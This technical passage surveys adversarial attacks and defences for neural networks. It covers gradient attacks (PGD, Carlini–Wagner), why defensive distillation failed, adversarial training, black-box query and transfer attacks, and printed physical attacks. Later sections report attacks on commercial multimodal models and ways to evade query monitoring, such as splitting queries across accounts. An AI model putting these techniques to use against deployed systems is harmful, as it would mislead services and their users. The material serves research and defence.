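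Real networks behave in much the same way. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked an ordinary residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The network classified 32.7% of the test images correctly after the fast gradient sign method, but only 4.1% after an attack with seven smaller steps. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. One gradient step halved its accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, but raising the budget as far as 32 hardly lowered it further. This suggests that the loss does not keep rising in the direction of that step.

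### The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

The remedy in Kurakin and colleagues' paper is the basic iterative method, which repeats the signed step with a small length α:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇x L(xₖ, y)))

Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and within the legal range from 0 to 255. The attack used α = 1, so each step changed a pixel by one brightness level, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8, that gives ten steps, enough to change a pixel by the full 8 levels.

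They also made a targeted version, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often only makes the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The targeted version steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image. Even when only small perturbations were allowed, it made the network misclassify most images.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard. (The name is a little odd for an attack that climbs, but climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) It goes as follows:

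1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set, meaning that any point outside goes to the nearest point inside. In the L-infinity norm this is the same as clipping each value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
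5. If there is time, restart from other random points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

For example, a pixel with an original value of 0.500 and a budget of 0.031 can range from 0.469 to 0.531. If the attack starts at the original value with a step of 0.0125, and the gradient for this pixel stays positive, the first two steps move the pixel to 0.5125 and then 0.525. The third step would take it to 0.5375, which is outside the range, so the projection clips it to 0.531. It stays there while the gradient is positive. If changes elsewhere in the picture make the gradient negative, the next step moves the pixel back to 0.5185. From a random start at 0.482, the pixel would reach 0.531 in four steps if the gradient stayed positive.

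Restarting the attack from different points helps because a single run can end on a local peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST to resist attack. Its accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one start, 90.4% against 40 steps from each of 20 starts, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD takes the budget as given and looks for the highest loss within it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner returned to the older problem of finding the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class t. Their attack, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, solves

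minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

This resembles the L-BFGS attack, except that the weight c now multiplies the misclassification term, so a larger c puts more emphasis on changing the label. The main difference is in f, which Carlini and Wagner compute from the network's raw class scores Zᵢ, called logits, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ )

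With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class exceeds the target class, and it is zero once the target's score is at least as high. A positive κ makes the optimiser continue until the target's score is higher by κ, so the model misclassifies the input more confidently.

The linear cat classifier had a margin of 0.9 and a weight vector of length 0.554, so a perturbation of length r along the weights gives the objective r² + c · max(0.9 − 0.554r, 0). With c = 3, the best r is 0.83, which lowers the margin to 0.44 and leaves the label as "cat". When c is 5.9 or more, the best r is 1.62, the exact distance to the boundary. A larger r would only increase r², because the second term is already zero.

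The right value of c for a deep network isn't known beforehand, so the attack finds it by binary search. It runs the whole optimisation for one value of c, raises c if the attack fails, lowers it if it succeeds, and keeps the closest adversarial example found. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations, because the first few optimisation steps then went towards changing the label without regard to distance. In their comparison of methods, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 optimisation steps.

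There is also the requirement that every pixel stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps, because it changes the point without their taking account of it. So the attack introduces a new variable w for each pixel and sets

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is valid whatever w is, and the optimiser can change w freely. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.982. At the end, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels an image file can store. If the rounding spoils the result, the attack adjusts single pixels until the result is as good as before.

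The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until it can no longer find an adversarial example. The L-infinity attack penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold. Penalising only the largest change works poorly, because the optimiser reduces the change to one pixel while the change to another grows.

The L2 attack improved considerably on DeepFool. The average distance to the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.85 to 0.17, but the attack ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks. There was less to gain in the L-infinity norm. In the paper's own results for the easiest class on CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.0092 for the new attack and 0.0078 for the iterated sign method, although the paper describes its attacks as never worse than earlier ones.

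### How defensive distillation failed

The most promising defence of the time was defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It depends on a version of softmax with a temperature T:

probability of class i = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains a network at a high T, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A badly written seven might get 0.6 for "seven" and 0.4 for "one". The defender then trains a second network of the same architecture at the same high T, using these probabilities as labels, and sets T back to 1 for use. Defenders hoped the softer labels would keep the second network from fitting the training images too tightly and so make it smoother.

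Papernot and colleagues tested the defence against an attack that makes large changes to a few input values, chosen using the gradients of the network's output probabilities. With distillation at T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients also shrank. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

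Those tiny gradients came from the change of temperature. During training, the softmax divides every raw score by 100, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger. When T returns to 1, the softmax receives these larger scores undivided. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the sum of the raw scores' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

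Suppose a network has two classes, and the raw score for "cat" is 5 higher than the score for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 0.9933, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the cat score is 0.9933 − 1 = −0.0067, which is small but usable. If distillation stretches the lead to 500, the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally compute with can't represent anything so small, so the computer stores 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The slope is then exactly zero, and a signed step leaves the picture unchanged. A loss on the raw scores still gives the attacker a signal, because their difference is still 500 and the attacker can detect a change to the picture that lowers it to 490.

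*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) attacked distilled networks on MNIST by shrinking the scores before the softmax and making two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack reached the chosen class for 96.4% of images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's full attack, a few weeks later, succeeded on every image tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10, in all three norms. For a randomly chosen target class, the average L2 distance was 2.2 on distilled MNIST networks against 1.76 on ordinary ones, and 0.60 against 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may have made attacks a little harder, but a distance of 0.60 is still invisible in a small colour picture. Varying the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST had no visible effect on the distance (correlation −0.05), although the older attack failed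 more often as the temperature rose.

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence a second time without using its gradients. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network with κ = 40 fooled the distilled network nearly every time, while κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks. Dividing the scores by T should have made the fast gradient sign method work against the defence, but it didn't, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. The follow-up paper *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

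### Training as a min-max problem

Distillation had tried to make adversarial examples hard to compute. Mądry and colleagues started from what a robust network would have to achieve, which is a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If the defender could make the average worst-case loss nearly zero, no perturbation in Δ would fool the network on typical images, whatever method the attacker used. The formula also covers earlier work, such as training on fast gradient sign images, which solves the inner problem with a single step.

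Adversarial training solves both problems in alternation. On CIFAR-10, one update worked like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack the current network with PGD from a random start, using seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, with the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and take an ordinary training step.

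Each update changes the network, so the old perturbations no longer suit it, and the procedure computes a new one each time an image comes up. This takes seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, or about eight times the computation of ordinary training.

A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies step 4 even though the worst δ depends on the weights. If δ* is the worst perturbation for the current weights, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with δ* held fixed. For example, if the loss is (θ − δ)² with δ between −1 and 1, the worst δ at θ = 0.5 is −1. With δ fixed at −1, the slope in θ is 2(0.5 + 1) = 3. The worst-case loss for positive θ is (θ + 1)², whose slope at 0.5 is also 3.

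The theorem requires a smooth loss and a global maximum. Neither condition strictly holds, because rectified linear units have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that training at a local maximum still lowers the loss on that adversarial example. Their main evidence is that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

### Many peaks of similar height

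If PGD missed much worse perturbations, adversarial training would protect the network only against PGD. To check, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, so the attacks had not all reached the same maximum. Some end points even lay in directions that should have lowered the loss according to the gradient at the original image, which the simple linear explanation cannot account for.

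From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss won't find inputs with much higher loss than PGD finds. The evidence supports the conjecture, but it covers only ten images and one search method. There could be an isolated higher peak that none of the starting points led to, and the gain from restarts on MNIST shows that small differences in loss can still decide whether the predicted label changes.

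The table shows whether a weaker attack is enough for training. It compares the accuracy of the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of training.

| Training images | Clean test images | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on fast gradient sign images did better on such images than on clean ones, and failed completely against PGD. The single-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust. (With smaller budgets the loss is often straight enough for one step to be adequate.)

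PGD training lowered this network's clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. A narrower version lost more, falling from 92.7% to 79.4%, and very small MNIST networks predicted the same class for every input. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, and a boundary that goes round every box needs a larger network. Later theoretical work on this loss of accuracy shows that network size can't be the only cause.

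On MNIST the method did far better, with 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.3. Judging by the trained weights, this was because the network ignored small changes to black background pixels. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer had any effect, and each set pixels below some threshold to zero. This shortcut isn't available for colour photographs. Thresholding alone wasn't enough even on MNIST, since networks with hand-built thresholding but no adversarial training failed on every test image under attack.

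### TRADES, and the recipe in use now

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into images that the network gets wrong anyway and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · maximum over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f is the whole classifier. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises the largest disagreement between the predictions for an image and its perturbed version x′. The defender sets the balance between the two terms with λ. With 1/λ = 1, a wide residual network reached 88.64% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.14% under a 20-step PGD attack. With 1/λ = 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.30% and 47.04% in the same comparison.

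PGD scores from 2017 or 2019 aren't comparable with current ones, because researchers now use AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks from 2020. The training method, however, is still in use. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the TRADES loss with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a setup similar to that of Mądry and colleagues. But it trains on far more data, adding between 1 million and 50 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Another group released them in 2023, so the recipe was available well before 2025.

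Other work from 2026 follows the same pattern. *SORA* (2026), which is about forms of adversarial training that need less computation, includes TRADES among its comparison methods, with ten PGD steps and 1/λ = 6. It measures the disagreement in the second term by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) also combines TRADES with diffusion images. It gives no standard deviations for its large networks because repeating the training would have taken too much computation.

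Long training leads to robust overfitting, in which the gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on new ones widens. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including stopping early, altering the training images at random, and averaging the weights from different points of the training run.

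## From 2016: attacks without access to the gradient

PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack need the model's weights, which companies that sell access to a classifier usually keep private. An attacker can still craft perturbations using another model, or using the scores or labels the service returns.

### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers that they could only query, by training rough copies of them. Random noise was useless as training data because it doesn't resemble real inputs, so they built a set of synthetic images:

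1. Collect a few realistic inputs, such as ten handwritten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target for the label of each input, and train a substitute network on the answers.
3. For each input x with label y, compute the gradient of the substitute's score for y, and add the new input x + λ · sign(∇x F_y) to the set, with λ = 0.1. This explores the directions in which the output changes fastest.
4. Return to step 2 with the larger set.

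Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target.

One target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks automatically from data its customers uploaded. The network's accuracy on MNIST was 94.97%. The substitute evidently doesn't have to be very accurate for the attack to work. One whose training started from 150 test images reached only 81.2% accuracy, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the digits perturbed using it at ε = 0.3. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was 67%, and the attack still succeeded on 78.72% of the digits.

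The researchers also trained digit classifiers through Amazon's and Google's services. After 800 queries to each, the Amazon model, a simple linear classifier, misclassified 96.19% of the perturbed digits, and the Google model misclassified 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the method to other pairs of model types, including decision trees.

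### Ensembles, and why targeted transfer is harder

For ordinary photographs, an attacker can download trained networks instead of training a substitute. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues used each of five public networks to perturb 100 ImageNet photographs, then tested the results on the other four. Untargeted perturbations fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted perturbations always produced the chosen class on the network they were made for, but at most 4% of the time on another network.

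To find out why, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks assigned to points on a plane through the input space around one photograph. One axis of the plane was the gradient of VGG-16, one of the networks, and the other was a random direction. The border of the correct region was in nearly the same place for all five networks, which helps untargeted perturbations to transfer. Farther out, the networks assigned different labels to the same point, so a step that leads to "orange" on one network may lead to something else on another. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane. The gradients of the different networks were also almost perpendicular, so following one network's gradient does little to move an image towards a chosen class on another.

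Their remedy was to attack several networks at once:

minimise −log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here pᵢ(x′) is the probability that network i assigns to the target class, the weights αᵢ sum to one, and d measures distortion. A perturbation that works on every network in the ensemble is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. Liu and colleagues left out one network at a time and attacked the other four. The network left out predicted the target label 11% of the time for GoogLeNet, 24% for VGG-16, and 38% to 46% for three residual networks. The residual networks were fooled more often, probably because the ensemble always contained two close relatives of the one left out.

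These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas an L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits each change to at most 8. They had some effect even on Clarifai, a commercial service with unknown training data and its own set of labels. The researchers judged that 18% of the targeted perturbations from an ensemble produced a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those from VGG-16 alone.

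### Momentum and input variation

Repeating the gradient step makes a perturbation more effective on the surrogate but often less effective elsewhere, because it adapts too closely to one network. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇x L(xₖ, y) / ‖∇x L(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

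Dividing each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values puts all steps on the same scale. Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 in three successive steps. The ordinary attack raises the pixel, lowers it and raises it again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, so the pixel rises every time. Small reversals that may be peculiar to the surrogate no longer affect the direction. The method raised the share of perturbations that transferred from Inception-v3 to its successor, Inception-v4, from 22.8% to 48.8%, and won both attack contests at a 2017 machine-learning conference.

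In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described an attack that randomly enlarges the picture slightly and pads it with black borders before half of the gradient computations, chosen at random. The perturbation therefore has to work on many versions of the image. The table shows the paper's success rates for untargeted perturbations made on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 15 on the scale from 0 to 255. The last column is for a version of Inception-v3 trained partly on perturbed images from other networks.

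| Attack on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 itself | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Repeated steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| With input variation | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

Both techniques are still in use, but neither always helps. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input variation can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robustly trained, and that resizing causes most of the reduction.

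### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can work on it directly. The simplest method changes one pixel value at a time. Let eᵢ be a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and let h be a small number. Then

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / (2h)

Estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time takes two queries per value. An input to Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. *ZOO* (2017) instead estimates the slope for 128 values at a time, updates those, and moves on to others. It minimises a version of Carlini and Wagner's objective that uses the logarithms of the output probabilities, since the attacker can't see the raw scores. For large images, it searches for a 32 × 32 pattern and enlarges it to cover the image.

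In untargeted attacks, ZOO made Inception-v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 photographs. It used up to 384,000 queries per photograph, and the average L2 distortion was about three times that of the white-box attack. Targeted attacks needed more queries. Getting the model to classify a bagel as a "grand piano" took 15,227 rounds of 128 values, or about 3.9 million queries, before the first success.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, changes all the values at once. James Spall published the method in 1992, and researchers later used it against defended image classifiers and neural ODEs. The attacker draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, makes two queries, and computes

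ĝ = [ L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ] / (2h) · v

To see why this estimates the gradient g, expand the loss around x:

L(x ± hv) = L(x) ± h(g·v) + (h²/2) vᵀHv ± …

where H contains the second derivatives. Subtracting one from the other removes L(x) and the term with H, and leaves 2h(g·v) plus an error of order h³. For small h the estimate is therefore (g·v)v, and its i-th entry is

ĝᵢ = gᵢ + Σ gⱼvⱼvᵢ (summed over all j other than i)

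because vᵢ² = 1. Each product vⱼvᵢ is +1 as often as −1, so the sum averages to zero and the estimate is correct on average. But any single estimate mixes the slopes of all the other pixel values into each entry. The terms in the sum are uncorrelated, and each has variance gⱼ², so the variance of entry i is the sum of all the other gⱼ². Adding this up over all n entries counts each gⱼ² exactly n − 1 times:

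total variance = (n − 1) · ‖g‖²

For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, the typical error is √3,071, or about 55 times as long as the gradient itself. Averaging k independent pairs of queries divides the variance by k. The cosine of the angle between the average and the true gradient, which would be 1 for a perfect estimate, is then about

1 / √(1 + (n − 1)/k)

So k has to grow in proportion to n to keep the same quality. Even with as many pairs as pixel values, the cosine is only about 0.71. The one-at-a-time method would have given nearly the exact gradient with the same number of queries.

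Random directions are useful because an attack can succeed with much less accurate gradient estimates than that. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used natural evolution strategies (NES), which in this form differs from SPSA only in drawing the entries of v from a normal distribution. The attack used 50 queries for each estimate and then took an ordinary PGD step. On Inception-v3, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, it made the model predict a randomly chosen target class for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

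By the formula above, an estimate from 25 pairs has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient of Inception-v3. But 11,550 queries allow 231 steps, and much of the error in different steps cancels. If the gradient stayed the same at every step, the combined estimate from all 5,775 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it, compared with about 0.002 for a typical random direction. This partial alignment is enough because a fully aligned perturbation is many times stronger than necessary.

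Ilyas and colleagues report that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimates such as ZOO's. The comparison is loose, because ZOO minimises L2 distance while NES only has to stay within a fixed L-infinity budget. The saving more likely comes from NES changing the whole image at every step and stopping as soon as the label changes. Its random directions can't explain the saving, because if the gradient is spread evenly over the image, 128 estimates along random directions are on average only as well aligned with it as 128 estimates that each change a single pixel value.

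They also attacked a model that returns only its top label and that label's score. The attacker usually can't see the target class's score for the original image, so the attack starts from a picture of the target class. It then gradually reduces the permitted distance from the original, using NES to keep the target class as the top label. This succeeded for 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. A similar attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, made Google's commercial image-labelling service label a photograph of skiers as "dog". This was a single demonstration, but it worked even though neither the list of classes nor the meaning of the scores was public.

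### Random search without a gradient

An attacker can also skip estimating the gradient and keep any change that helps. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, fix a set of perpendicular directions, pick one at random, and either add it to the image or subtract it, depending on the scores. The attack takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, uses larger changes. In its L-infinity form it works like this:

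1. Start with vertical stripes, in which each colour value is either ε above or ε below the original.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and for each colour channel choose +ε or −ε at random.
3. Set the perturbation inside the square to these values and query the target.
4. Keep the change if the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival falls, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

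Every trial in Square Attack uses the full budget, except where values are clipped to the legal range. The best perturbation in the linear model also moves every value by the full ε. A square changes many neighbouring values together, and convolutional networks are sensitive to such changes because their filters cover small patches. The search has no gradient estimate whose variance could grow with dimension, but it may still need many trials because a larger image has more squares to set. It only compares scores, so it also works when a model's gradients are zero or misleading, which is why AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, includes it.

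### Labels only

For targets that return only labels, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with the fraction of randomly noised copies of the image that the model gives the target label. If 30 of 50 copies get that label, the score is 0.6. NES can then adjust the image to raise this score. But each of the 50 points in an estimate now needs 50 queries, so one step takes 2,500. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

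The Boundary Attack, published by Wieland Brendel and colleagues at about the same time, works directly from the model's labels, without constructing a score. It starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, or a photograph of the target class for a targeted attack. It then takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original picture the same, followed by a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new picture; otherwise it goes back and tries another direction. It shortens its steps when too many attempts fail. The picture moves along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original. A hundred successful steps that each cut the distance by 1% would reduce it from 10 to 3.7, but failed attempts also use queries and don't help the attack choose its next direction.

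HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen and colleagues (2019), makes use of both kinds of answer. Each round has three parts:

1. Search between the original picture and the current adversarial example, halving the interval each time, until the picture is almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Add B small random vectors uᵦ of equal length to this picture, and query each result. Let φᵦ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average of φᵦuᵦ estimates the direction that leads most directly into the wrong region.
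3. Take a step in that direction, shortening it if the label becomes correct again, and return to step 1.

(The full method also subtracts the average of φ to reduce variance.) The second part works only at the boundary, because elsewhere nearly all the labels agree and the average is just noise.

For a straight boundary and a CIFAR-10-sized image, an estimate from 100 labels has a cosine of about 0.14 with the true direction. The cosine rises to 0.41 with 1,000 labels and 0.82 with 10,000. Labels do no worse than scores here, since 1,000 queries spent on SPSA pairs would give 0.37. At a straight boundary, the attacker can infer from one label which side the opposite step would have landed on, without a second query. However, the attacker has to find the boundary again in every round, and real boundaries curve.

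### Transfer to commercial models in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on commercial systems mostly target multimodal models, which are language models that also accept pictures. The usual surrogates are public encoders such as CLIP, which turn pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. The attacker changes a picture until its list resembles that of another object, and hopes that the change misleads the commercial model in the same way. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes an attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 that uses an ensemble of four such encoders and a budget of 16/255. The success rates of its two methods were about 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target.

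Targeted transfer is still the harder task. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) got Claude 3.5 to report the chosen content in 26% of cases, compared with 7% for an earlier method. By the looser measure of fooling the model, the rates were 67% and 52%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that direct transfer is weaker against commercial models than against open ones, so its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 combine an ensemble with input variation, the techniques from 2016 and 2018.

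*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for the GPT-5 generation. Its attack altered both a photograph and its caption, with a single public model, ALBEF, as the surrogate. The target model was then asked whether the two matched.

| Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 72.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.5% |

The newer models resisted better, although all four are small versions of their kind. Getting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is also much easier than getting a chosen description, and the changes to the caption make it impossible to tell how much the altered pixels contributed. Altered pictures can also fool larger and newer models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary browser interfaces,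 described a perturbed picture of a dog as tools. These examples show that targeted transfer is possible, but not how often it works.

### Rate limits and query monitoring

Query limits most hinder attackers who need many queries. At one query per second, the median NES attack of 2018 (11,550 queries) would take a little over three hours, and the label-only version (2.7 million) about a month. Money was a smaller obstacle. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, at which rate the two attacks would cost about $22 and $6,500.

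The owner of a model can also look for signs of a query attack, which sends a long series of nearly identical pictures, many of them close to a decision boundary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes three ways to do this. The first compares each account's queries with one another. The second, Blacklight, computes short fingerprints of overlapping parts of each query, so that near-copies share many fingerprints. The third detects runs of queries in which the two most probable classes are almost tied.

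Monitoring can be very effective against attacks that weren't designed to avoid it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected 95% of the runs of one existing label-only attack and every run of the others. But the paper's own attack evaded it, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection* also reports an evasion. Similarity checks can also raise false alarms, for example when an honest customer submits nearly identical frames from a security camera. Attackers can get around checks on individual accounts by dividing their queries among many users, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016.

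These measures do little against attacks transferred from a public surrogate model, because the attacker tests all the trial changes on their own computer and may send the target only one picture.

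## From 2016: attacks on physical objects, and on text

In all the attacks so far, the network receives exactly the numbers that the attacker computed. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign has less control. The printer shifts the colours, the light changes, and the attacker doesn't choose the camera's distance or angle. With text, the network receives the altered words intact, but the attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount.

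### Printed perturbations

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They printed perturbed ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to Inception v3. With pixel changes of at most 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, the network's accuracy on fast gradient sign images was about 36% both before and after this process. On images from the iterative attack that targets the least likely class, accuracy rose from 1% to 60%. The iterative attack probably lost more of its effect because its repeated steps produce finer patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily.

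Distance also affects how well a physical attack works. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, attacked YOLO, a detector. Unlike a classifier, which gives a whole picture one label, a detector has to find each object in a scene, draw a box around it and label it. They printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found signs perturbed by repeated gradient steps only 45% as often as clean ones, but at 1.5 metres it found them 96% as often. They concluded that moving the camera disrupts most attacks. However, fast gradient sign images made against a traffic-sign classifier worked better from farther away. YOLO found those signs 70% as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres, because the perturbations were coarser and so easier to see at a distance.

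### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the distortions part of the optimisation. Let t be a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, drawn at random from a distribution T that the attacker chooses. The classifier sees t(x′) instead of x′. To make it output the class y*, the attacker solves

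maximise over x′ the average over t of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class across all views. The second penalises visible changes, measured by d, a distance between colours that roughly matches human perception.

Climbing this objective requires the gradient of an average. Since T doesn't depend on x′, this is the same as the average of the gradients, and the chain rule gives each of them:

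∇ log P(y* | t(x′)) = Jₜᵀ · ∇z log P(y* | z), with z = t(x′)

The matrix Jₜ holds the rate at which each pixel of the view changes with each value the attacker controls. For a solid object, x′ is the colour pattern on its surface, and t renders the object from some viewpoint. Each pixel of the rendering is then a weighted sum of the pattern's values plus a constant, so t(x′) = Mx′ + b and Jₜ is M. It is impossible to average over every view, but a random sample gives an estimate that is correct on average. Athalye and colleagues ran projected gradient descent with 40 views per step, at least eight of them new.

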